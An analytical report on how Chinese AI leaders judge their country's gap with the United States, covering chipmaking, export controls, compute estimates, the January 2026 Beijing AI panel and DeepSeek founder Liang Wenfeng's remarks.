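# How Chinese AI Researchers and Industry Leaders Assess Their Country's Technological Gaps

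## Background on AI chips, chipmaking and export controls

Chinese companies build AI models that compete with the best American ones. They use fewer and weaker chips because the United States and its allies restrict the chips and chipmaking machines that China can buy. Chinese researchers, engineers and executives often discuss how far behind this leaves their country, and they disagree.

In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, founder of Huawei, the electronics company that designs China's leading AI chips, told the *People's Daily* that worries about chips were unnecessary. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) translates and annotates the interview. Seven months later Tang Jie, founder of the model developer Zhipu, told a Beijing conference that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", according to the transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI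 Conversation of 2026* (2026). The two remarks do not contradict each other, because Ren was talking about the computing power Huawei gets by linking many chips together, while Tang was comparing the finished models that Chinese companies give away with those that American companies keep closed. Ren conceded in the same interview that a single Huawei chip was a generation behind. Judging whether either remark is true requires knowing what goes into a chip and what people count as a gap.

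### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the calculations that AI models require. The American company Nvidia designs the leading accelerators, which are graphics processors, or GPUs. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. Both companies' designs are of little use unless a factory can make the chips.

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer; shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which leading chips require, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers use an older type of machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). The main Chinese lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has a very small share of the lithography market. According to CSET, a research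 centre at Georgetown University, Dutch suppliers had 79% of lithography sales in 2024 and Japanese suppliers had 17%. SMEE has about 4% of the market for "i-line" tools, which print older kinds of chip.

By contrast, Chinese firms have gained market share in other chipmaking tools. Between 2019 and 2024, their share rose from under 3% to almost 9% for etching and cleaning tools, which engrave the printed pattern and wash off what remains, and from 2% to 7% for deposition tools, which coat the wafer with thin films. CSET warns that market share lags behind engineering progress. Its data also exclude machines that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, and would not include a working prototype in a closed laboratory.

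Chip factories combine all these tools. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips, and SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's leading contract manufacturer and Huawei's partner. The industry names each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres, but the names no longer match any measured length. Transistor density is therefore a more reliable comparison. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, puts the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre and SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million.

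Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters as much to the cost. It falls exponentially as each piece of silicon, or die, gets larger. At a hypothetical rate of one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, about 67% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would have no defects, compared with 51% of dies measuring 665. Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 flagship to about 400 in its 2026 flagship, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

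The logic die does the arithmetic and needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside it. SK Hynix leads the HBM market and competes with Samsung, also of South Korea. China's largest memory maker is CXMT. Chinese HBM is two generations behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. It is also so scarce that memory limits Huawei's production in 2026 more than anything else does. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms, so a chip described as Chinese may be Chinese mainly in its design.

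Packaging then joins logic and memory on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package, and TSMC plans much bigger packages for its successors. China is better placed in packaging than in lithography. CSET notes that four of the ten largest contract packaging and testing firms by 2024 revenue have their headquarters in China, though that ranking covers ordinary as well as advanced packaging. But each component added to a package is another that can fail, and when a package fails, its good dies and expensive memory are lost too.

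Data centre operators link the packaged chips together. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs so tightly that they work as one machine, called a supernode. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. How much of the chips' theoretical speed a customer gets depends on software. Developers have built most AI code on Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature.

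### Training and inference

Developers use this equipment in two ways. The first is training, in which the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working at once. Slow links between chips waste expensive hardware because each chip sits idle while it waits for data from the others.

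Inference means running the finished model for users. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which is mostly arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, the chip produces the answer piece by piece and repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed determines how fast it can produce the answer. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore work well for inference but poorly for training. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, to comply with American limits on sales to China. A country could have enough computing power to run chatbots for hundreds of millions of people but too little to train their replacements.

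### How people state a gap

The simplest measure of a technological gap is the time since the leader first had something as good as what the follower has now. Chip executives often count product generations instead, which depend on how often a company releases a new chip family. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022, and Blackwell and Rubin have followed it. Analysts of computing power, or compute, count chips or convert them into a common unit, usually the H100. Model developers compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

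Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 show how much the choice matters. In the table, a PFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and a TFLOPS is one trillion.

| Measure, 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |
| Arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4-fold |
| Accelerators produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | about 4-fold |
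| Peak arithmetic of one chip | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75-fold |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | about 26-fold |
| Time | half the speed of an H100 | H100 on sale since 2022 | about four years |

The per-dollar rows are based on an assumed price of $20,000 for a Huawei chip, and all the figures use theoretical performance, before any loss to immature software. The total is more reliable, because the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants the export controls kept, also arrived at about 4% of Nvidia's output for 2026, although it credited Huawei with two million chips. Both comparisons cover only Huawei and Nvidia, and leave out other chip designers in both countries and the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms already own or rent abroad.

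Growth makes the different measures of the gap diverge further. Suppose the leader's compute triples every year and the follower stays exactly two years behind. When the leader has 9 units of compute, the follower has 1; a year later they have 27 and 3. The lag is still two years and the ratio is still nine to one, but the difference has tripled, from 8 units to 24.

Benchmark scores tend to understate how far weaker models trail, because many tests have a maximum score and good models cluster just below it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. The gap looks larger when measured in time. On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026, and never by less than four. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download,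 lagged closed ones by four months in early 2026. Epoch AI also gives that gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog the likes of OpenAI within three to five years at 20% or less, in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried. His forecast is compatible with a four-month gap, because a company can stay close behind the leader for years and still have very little chance of overtaking it.

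### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

American restrictions applied first to Huawei. In 2020, when the company was already on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, the United States extended its licensing rules to any firm in the world that used American technology to make Huawei's chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office responsible for export controls, extended restrictions to China as a whole, covering Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and equipment for making advanced chips.

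The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes in detail how Nvidia and BIS then responded to each other. Nvidia cut the speed of the link between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, BIS began to judge chips by total processing performance and performance density, which brought both products under the controls, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

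In December 2024, BIS imposed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on equipment for advanced packaging. The controls covered South Korean companies operating in China as well as American ones. Huawei already had a stock of Samsung memory, which Epoch AI expects it to finish using in chips in 2026.

US policy became harder to predict in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In April, according to Caixin Global (2025), the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China. By August the government had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.

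China's internet regulator raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 chip in July, and from about August the government blocked sales in practice, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

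On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20, in return for a 25% payment. The government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legality of this arrangement as open to dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It caps shipments of a product to China at half the amount American customers have received, and requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export.

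That same week Chinese officials told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country, and told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. The companies had ordered more than two million, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. Reuters's sources could not say whether Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers, wanted to bargain with Washington, or had not decided. In late February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first ones did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August, and that most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland.

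### Where insiders speak, and what they stand to gain

What speakers have reason to say depends on the setting. A front-page interview in a state newspaper encourages confidence, but Schneider points out that Huawei and the Chinese government gain if Washington thinks Chinese chipmaking is weak, because loosening the controls then looks like a small concession. Huang has reason to present Huawei as formidable, because that supports the case for letting Nvidia sell. At conferences, researchers address officials as well as colleagues. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) cites one analyst's suggestion that the gloomy speeches of January 2026 were an attempt to get Beijing to allow H200 purchases. A founder meeting investors needs to present the gap as expensive but possible to close. Chip executives who write in journals about missing machines may hope to supply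 them, and China's main state chip fund has over $47 billion to invest in its current phase, with lithography among the likely priorities. False statements on an earnings call can bring legal trouble, though executives still choose what to leave out. None of these motives makes a statement untrue, and some statements run against the speaker's interest. Tang spoke of a widening gap within days of Zhipu's stock market listing, when its new shareholders would have preferred better news.

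## The January 2026 panel in Beijing and the size of the computing gap

Tang made his remark about a widening gap at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Other speakers included Lin Junyang of Alibaba; Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist; and Yang Zhilin, founder of the start-up Moonshot AI. DeepSeek did not attend. Tang, Lin and Yao then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The moderator, Li Guangmi, finished by asking how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to change first.

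Only Lin gave a number for the chance, and Yao thought it was high, but much of the English-language press reported that leading Chinese researchers put it below 20%. There are two English versions of the discussion. ChinaTalk translated about half of a 40-page transcript that a Chinese technology blog had released. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* includes some exchanges that ChinaTalk cut, but shortens many of the answers.

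### Four answers to Li's question

Yao answered first and was the most optimistic. He called the probability "quite high" because Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on it, as they have done with electric vehicles. He said China already had plenty of electricity and infrastructure but needed more chipmaking capacity, especially lithography machines, and better software to run on the chips. Its AI companies also needed business customers who would pay, at home or abroad. Above all, he said, China needed more people willing to work on problems nobody had yet shown to be solvable.

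Yao did not say whether the probability was already high or would be high only if China met these conditions. The difference matters because export controls make the lithography condition very hard to meet. When Li asked earlier in the discussion which company was most likely to lead if a new approach to AI emerged in 2027, Yao chose OpenAI. He therefore seems to have been confident that Chinese companies could overtake others using known methods, but less confident that they would invent the next method. Carmakers can take the lead using known methods, but it is less clear that AI developers can if each new method gives its inventor a long head start.

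An estimate from outside the panel supports the condition about paying customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yao had explained earlier why a modestly better model could earn much more. In Yao's example, the best model completes eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks, and a weaker one completes five or six. The employee does not know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so someone has to check them all. Many American companies will therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $50 or $20, which gives the best model's developer more money to spend on chips.

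Lin was much more cautious. He called the question dangerous because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He said American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, he said, while Alibaba's team used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments.

He did see some advantage in having few chips. Developers who are short of chips have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while those with plenty have little reason to do so and sometimes waste chips on training runs that lead nowhere. A Chinese company might even design a model and a chip together. Alibaba had missed one chance to do so in 2021, when its chip team asked Lin whether models would still use the transformer, the standard design for language models, in three years, which is about how long a new chip takes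 to develop. Lin replied that he did not know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Models did still use the transformer, and he told the panel that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

Li then pressed him for a number. Lin said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic" given the historical factors.

Yang Qiang, who gave no number, compared AI to the internet. The internet began in the United States, but Chinese companies soon used it to build world-leading products such as the messaging app WeChat. He expected the same of consumer AI but thought business products would take longer because Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software. He suggested that Chinese developers learn from Palantir, an American company that adapts general AI tools to each client's work.

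Tang, who spoke last, also gave no number. He accepted that China trailed in research, particularly in company laboratories, but he thought younger researchers were more willing to take risks and that conditions for them were improving. He said the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for research and less delivery work.

### Tang's case for a widening gap

Tang had made his best-known remark in his own talk earlier that day. Chinese companies had released strong open-weight models in 2025, and some people had concluded that China was overtaking the United States. Tang objected that American companies keep most of their large models closed. A ranking of open models therefore includes the best Chinese systems but not the best American ones.

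American companies keep their best models closed, which is a good reason to think that the gap is larger than rankings of open models suggest. But they were already doing this a year earlier, so it does not show that the gap is growing. To show that, Tang would have needed measurements from two dates, or a reason to expect American developers to improve faster from then on. Their greater compute might be such a reason, but he did not rely on it in that passage.

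Translations of Tang's claim also differ in strength. In ChinaTalk's version the gap "might still be widening", while in Geopolitechs's it only "may not have narrowed". The weaker version is easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's index, where China's lag at the time was shorter than its average since 2023.

On the panel, Tang also gave a reason compute might come to matter less. He said developers had increased their training data from about 10 terabytes to 30 and could go to 100, but they might spend one or two billion on the larger run and get very little for it. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the improvement in a model for each unit of investment, and was confident that a more efficient approach would emerge during 2026. Such a discovery would help companies with few chips, but it would also help companies with many chips once they learned of it. It would therefore close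 the gap only if the method stayed secret for a while or brought little benefit at large scale. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and Western researchers have adopted some of DeepSeek's, as Mint reported that week.

### How 20% became "less than 20%"

Lin says 20% in both translations. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gave his estimate as less than 20%, as did Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. OODA Loop used the same figure in its headline, *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*.

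These outlets may have been right. In *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, a CNN analysis, Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" and then calling 20% very optimistic. Liu may have translated from a recording, while the editors of both published translations shortened what the panellists said. Lin was guessing on the spot, so the difference between 20% and slightly less hardly matters.

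The more serious error was presenting Lin's view as everyone's. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* attributed the figure to the researchers as a group. Business Today wrote that people at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views, and Semafor included Tencent among the companies whose officials had warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up. Yao, Tencent's representative, had said nearly the opposite. The Decoder and Liu did report his optimism, although The Decoder also wrote that he thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, a period that came from Li's question.

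Li had asked about China's prospects only in the last of four rounds. The first three covered how AI companies were specialising, what new methods might come next, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) led with the speakers' view that developers should move on from chatbots to agents.

Lin's number is also less pessimistic than the coverage made it seem. Several American companies are competing for first place, and if four of them shared the other 80% equally, each would have a 20% chance, the same as all the Chinese companies together.

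### Is American compute ten to a hundred times larger?

Capital spending gives a rough check on Lin's claim about compute. Mint reported a UBS estimate that China's leading internet companies invested about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers. That ratio matches the low end of Lin's range. But the Chinese total includes non-AI spending and leaves out Huawei and the state-owned telecoms operators, which also build data centres. It also excludes most of the cost of renting chips abroad, which companies usually record as an operating expense.

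Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because Chinese companies often get less compute for their money. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips provide about 3.4 times less compute per dollar than Nvidia's. If Chinese companies had bought only Huawei chips, a tenfold difference in spending would have meant a 34-fold difference in compute. They also buy Nvidia chips, so the true difference is smaller.

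Counting the chips themselves avoids this problem. Epoch AI published its newest count by country in October 2026, using customs records and figures for domestic production. It found that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By that measure, American compute is about seven times China's, a smaller gap than Lin suggested.

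However, the count goes by where chips are located, so China's total excludes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, for example, the compute is counted as Malaysia's. Mint reported that by January 2026 some Chinese companies were discussing renting Nvidia's newest Rubin chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Such arrangements are generally legal, but they are complicated and usually leave the Chinese developer with fewer chips than its American competitors.

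A count based on customs data probably includes some smuggled chips but not all of them, because one country's records can include chips that another's omit. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

Epoch AI has separately estimated, mainly from criminal indictments, journalism and trade data, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a Chinese total of about two million H100 equivalents. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers used outside China.

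Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so the five own about 14 million. The same essay estimates that about nine million of the 20 million are available for anyone to rent. Nobody knows what share Chinese companies use, but even a tenth would add 900,000 to the two million inside China.

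ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a full count of China's computing power. Adding up the known sources of chips, including smuggling and an estimate for Western cloud services, gives about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. Working backwards from how much AI Chinese companies and their customers use gives 2.8 million. The second method depends heavily on how much of China's stock is running at any moment, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it may appear. ChinaTalk assumes 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. At 30% the total would fall to about 1.9 million, and at 10% it would rise to about 5.6 million.

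The table compares these counts. The ratios in the last two rows use the 14 million H100 equivalents that the five American companies own. That figure slightly understates the American total because other American companies also own chips.

| What is counted | China | United States | Ratio | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of internet companies, 2025 (UBS) | $57 billion | about $570 billion | 10 | unclear | mostly left out |
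| Compute by location since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 10% of world total | 72% of world total | 7 | partly included | assigned to host country |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 (from Epoch AI's figures) | 1.3 million | 14 million | 11 | left out | left out |
| Compute available to Chinese users (ChinaTalk) | 2.7 million | 14 million | 5 | included | included |

As a comparison of the two countries, Lin's lower figure is about right if smuggling and foreign rentals are excluded, and somewhat too high if they are included. None of the counts shows a gap close to a hundredfold. Counts of known data centres would make the gap look larger, but Chinese operators disclose little about theirs. The Federal Reserve (2026), which compared known clusters of AI chips, warned that its Chinese figures covered only verified systems and were a lower bound.

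Lin may have been describing his own team's compute rather than China's. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that American compute might exceed "ours", then immediately compared his team with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, not far below the total for all of China. If the Qwen team had 170,000, or about 8% of the country's compute, OpenAI would have had ten times as much. A hundredfold difference would mean the team had only 17,000, which seems low for a team at one of China's largest cloud companies.

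Training also depends on how many chips a developer can use in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The gap could move further into Lin's range in later years. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Li told the panel that every leading developer's compute grew tenfold a year, which is too high at least for OpenAI. A country's stock has to grow as fast as the world's for it to keep its share. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about a twenty-sixth of Nvidia's, so if China relied on Huawei for most of its new compute, the ratio would rise well above ten. Imports, smuggling, rentals and other Chinese chipmakers would all slow that rise.

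### Serving customers or doing research

Lin's second point may matter more than the first. A developer serves its customers first because it cannot easily turn them away, and its researchers get the compute that is left. Suppose one company has 10 units of compute and needs 8 for its customers, while another has 100 and needs 50. The second has ten times as much compute overall but 25 times as much for research. Even if the national gap is close to the bottom of Lin's range, the gap in compute available for research could therefore be much larger.

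Research takes a lot of compute because most experiments fail. To test a new design, a team trains many small models to see which version works before it trains a large one. Lin said in his own talk that in 2023 his team at Alibaba did not have the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion instead. A method that works in a small model does not always work in a large one, so a team with few chips has to make more of its decisions on weaker evidence.

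There is still little evidence of a difference between the two countries. Lin gave no figures when he said that delivery took most of Alibaba's compute, and as a research leader he would naturally like more of it for research. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI has begun to estimate how five top developers, including OpenAI, divide their compute between research, training and serving users. Testing Lin's claim would require the same figures for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

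National totals also overstate the threat that the rest of American compute poses to Qwen. Epoch AI points out that the top AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents are less than a tenth of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Much of the remainder belongs to cloud companies, which rent it to all kinds of customers or use it for their own products. National comparisons therefore include a great deal of American and Chinese compute that nobody uses to develop leading models.

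But serving customers also brings in revenue and helps developers see where their models fail. Yao argued that a company with tens of thousands of employees could collect valuable data by having them use its models at work, while start-ups have to pay outside firms for something similar. The time and chips that Alibaba devotes to customers still contribute something to research, although they leave less for experiments that aren't tied to a product.

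### Were the speakers lobbying for Nvidia's chips?

When the panel met, Washington was about to publish its rules for H200 exports and Beijing had not yet decided whether to let the chips in. The analyst Semafor cited thought the speakers were trying to influence Beijing's decision. The timing and some of their remarks are consistent with that. According to Mint, the officials who told companies to buy H200s only if necessary counted advanced AI research as a necessary use. A company trying to qualify would say what Lin did, that its research was short of compute.

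The speakers had reasons to want H200 chips, since Alibaba and Tencent both train large models. Employees of Chinese technology companies told Mint that the H200 was no longer good enough for training the most advanced models, but a company could still use H200s to serve its customers and free better chips for research.

Other parts of the discussion fit the theory badly. No panellist mentions the H200 in either translation. Yao asked for Chinese lithography and software, which would reduce the need for Nvidia and which the government was already trying to develop. He and Lin also criticised their own side. Yao said Chinese researchers prefer safe problems and pay too much attention to benchmark rankings. Someone trying to persuade officials that chips were the main obstacle would have had little reason to mention these habits, which imported chips would not change. Lin also made a poor case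 for urgent imports when asked whether the growing compute gap frightened him. In Geopolitechs' version, he replied that he did not mind if his models were not the best in the world so long as they were useful.

Some of the speakers openly asked for help. Tang wanted the government to improve conditions for innovation, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and more compute for young researchers. People running AI companies probably hoped that officials were listening. That explains why they talked about shortages in public, but it is no reason to think they invented them, and the independent counts show that the shortage of compute is real.

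If they did hope to speed up H200 imports, they had little success at first. Liu cites a Reuters report that Beijing gave conditional approval in January for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek to buy a limited number. But the chips had still not arrived at the end of April, when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said Chinese AI must follow a path of independent innovation to withstand foreign pressure. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) partly attributes the delay to that policy. An appeal based on the race with OpenAI may also have been the wrong one for Beijing. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are more interested in putting AI to practical use than in building AI that matches humans at everything.

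## DeepSeek's founder on the gap, in 2024 and 2026

DeepSeek sent nobody to the January summit, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. The main sources for his views on the gap are a long interview in July 2024 and a long meeting with investors in May 2026, a transcript of which leaked that July. Liang said in the interview that Chinese companies trailed because they imitated others, but according to the transcript, he told the investors that the reason was a shortage of compute.

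### Originality and a fourfold inefficiency

Liang made his fortune at High-Flyer, an algorithmic hedge fund that funded DeepSeek's early research. High-Flyer owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which only the largest Chinese technology companies could match. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model so cheap to run that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu cut their own prices. *Waves*, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, interviewed Liang two months later, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* contains an English translation.

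The interviewer asked why DeepSeek had designed its own model structure when most Chinese companies copied that of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang replied that Llama was itself about two generations behind the best models in training efficiency and running costs. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best developers abroad to get the same result. Weaker model structures and training methods doubled the compute they needed. They also learned less from their data, so they needed twice as much of it, which doubled the compute again.

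Liang did not explain how he reached either figure. Multiplying them also assumes the two problems are separate. If a model with a better structure would also learn more from the same data, multiplying counts part of the disadvantage twice, and the true total is less than fourfold.

The fourfold figure describes efficiency, so a shortage of chips widens the gap further. A company that had a tenth of its rival's compute and needed four times as much for each result would effectively have a fortieth of its rival's compute.

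Liang thought DeepSeek could close the efficiency gap through research, and he cited V2 as evidence. V2's new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. A young researcher had proposed the idea out of personal interest, and a team spent months making it work.

He was more worried about the attitude of Chinese companies. Liang told *Waves* that although people often said China was one or two years behind, "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". A company that waits for others to invent something will always be behind, however quickly it copies. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions. They had capital but now lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He explained the weakness of Chinese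 chips in a similar way. Nvidia benefited from a Western technical community that could see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chip designers had only second-hand information.

Even in 2024, though, Liang saw compute as DeepSeek's main constraint. When the interviewer asked about raising money, he answered that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. His view had therefore changed less by 2026 than it first appears. He now said that chips explained the whole country's position, not only his company's.

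### How far to trust the transcript

Liang spoke to prospective investors online on 20 May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which carries a warning about errors in names and figures. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

There is good evidence that the meeting happened. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that Liang had told investors he would put research into artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of making money, which is also a main theme of the transcript. After the leak, DeepSeek told prospective investors in a second funding round that it was suspending the deal. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cited people who said this was partly because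 online reports of his remarks had frustrated Liang. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

The individual numbers are less reliable, and translators have added further errors. Chinese speakers count large sums in *yi*, units of 100 million. DeepSeek raised 500 *yi* yuan, or 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to the Chinese text that Sinocism (2026) prints beside its translation. Some English versions mistakenly give 500 billion yuan, which is hard to reconcile with the company's complaint that it could not afford a large training run.

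### Liang's figures for DeepSeek and its rivals

*DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by Zhang for the financial outlet Yicai, is the fullest English news report. According to Zhang, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. China could not buy the best chips and also invested less in AI than the United States. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, the family that includes the H100, and most had arrived in the previous two months.

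If that is right, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 until late March. It released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April, so most of the new hardware came too late to be used for much of the training. But in 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of this kind, as ChinaTalk noted when it published the interview. Patel may have guessed too high, counted weaker versions such as the H20 as whole chips, or included chips that High-Flyer did not share. Liang also had a reason to give investors a low figure, because they were paying for more chips.

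Liang also said that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about one-twentieth of their compute. By that ratio, OpenAI would have about 400,000 H100 equivalents, 20 times DeepSeek's 20,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.7 million, or 85 times DeepSeek's total. The two figures agree only if Liang left out the chips that OpenAI uses to serve customers and those chips make up about three-quarters of OpenAI's total.

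Taken literally, the one-twentieth figure also reverses what he told *Waves* in 2024, when he said Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. If DeepSeek needed only a twentieth as much by 2026, that would be an eightyfold improvement in less than two years. Much of this must come from a change in what he was comparing. The earlier figure was for the compute needed to reach the same result, while the later one was for companies' total resources. DeepSeek also matched its rivals' results only after a delay, during which it could learn which methods had worked.

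Reports disagree about how long that delay was. Zhang gives 12 to 18 months, while other versions of the transcript give 6 to 12. Some coverage mentions about two years, but that figure seems to refer to chips. According to *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, in the German magazine GameStar, Liang was comparing a Huawei supernode due in the second half of 2026 with an Nvidia system released two years before. He wanted to reduce the delay to between three and six months, which would mean halving it if it was 6 to 12 months and cutting it by at least two-thirds if it was 12 to 18. Both estimates are longer than the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones on Epoch AI's index in early 2026.

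He also said that the largest models abroad had about 800 billion active parameters, the ones used to process each token, or piece of a word, while China's best had tens of billions, about a tenth as many. GameStar and Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* put the Chinese figure at about 10 billion, but this is too low for DeepSeek's own flagship, V4-Pro. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* reports that V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. That is about a sixteenth of 800 billion. The American figure is harder to check because the leading American companies do not usually publish the size of their closed models.

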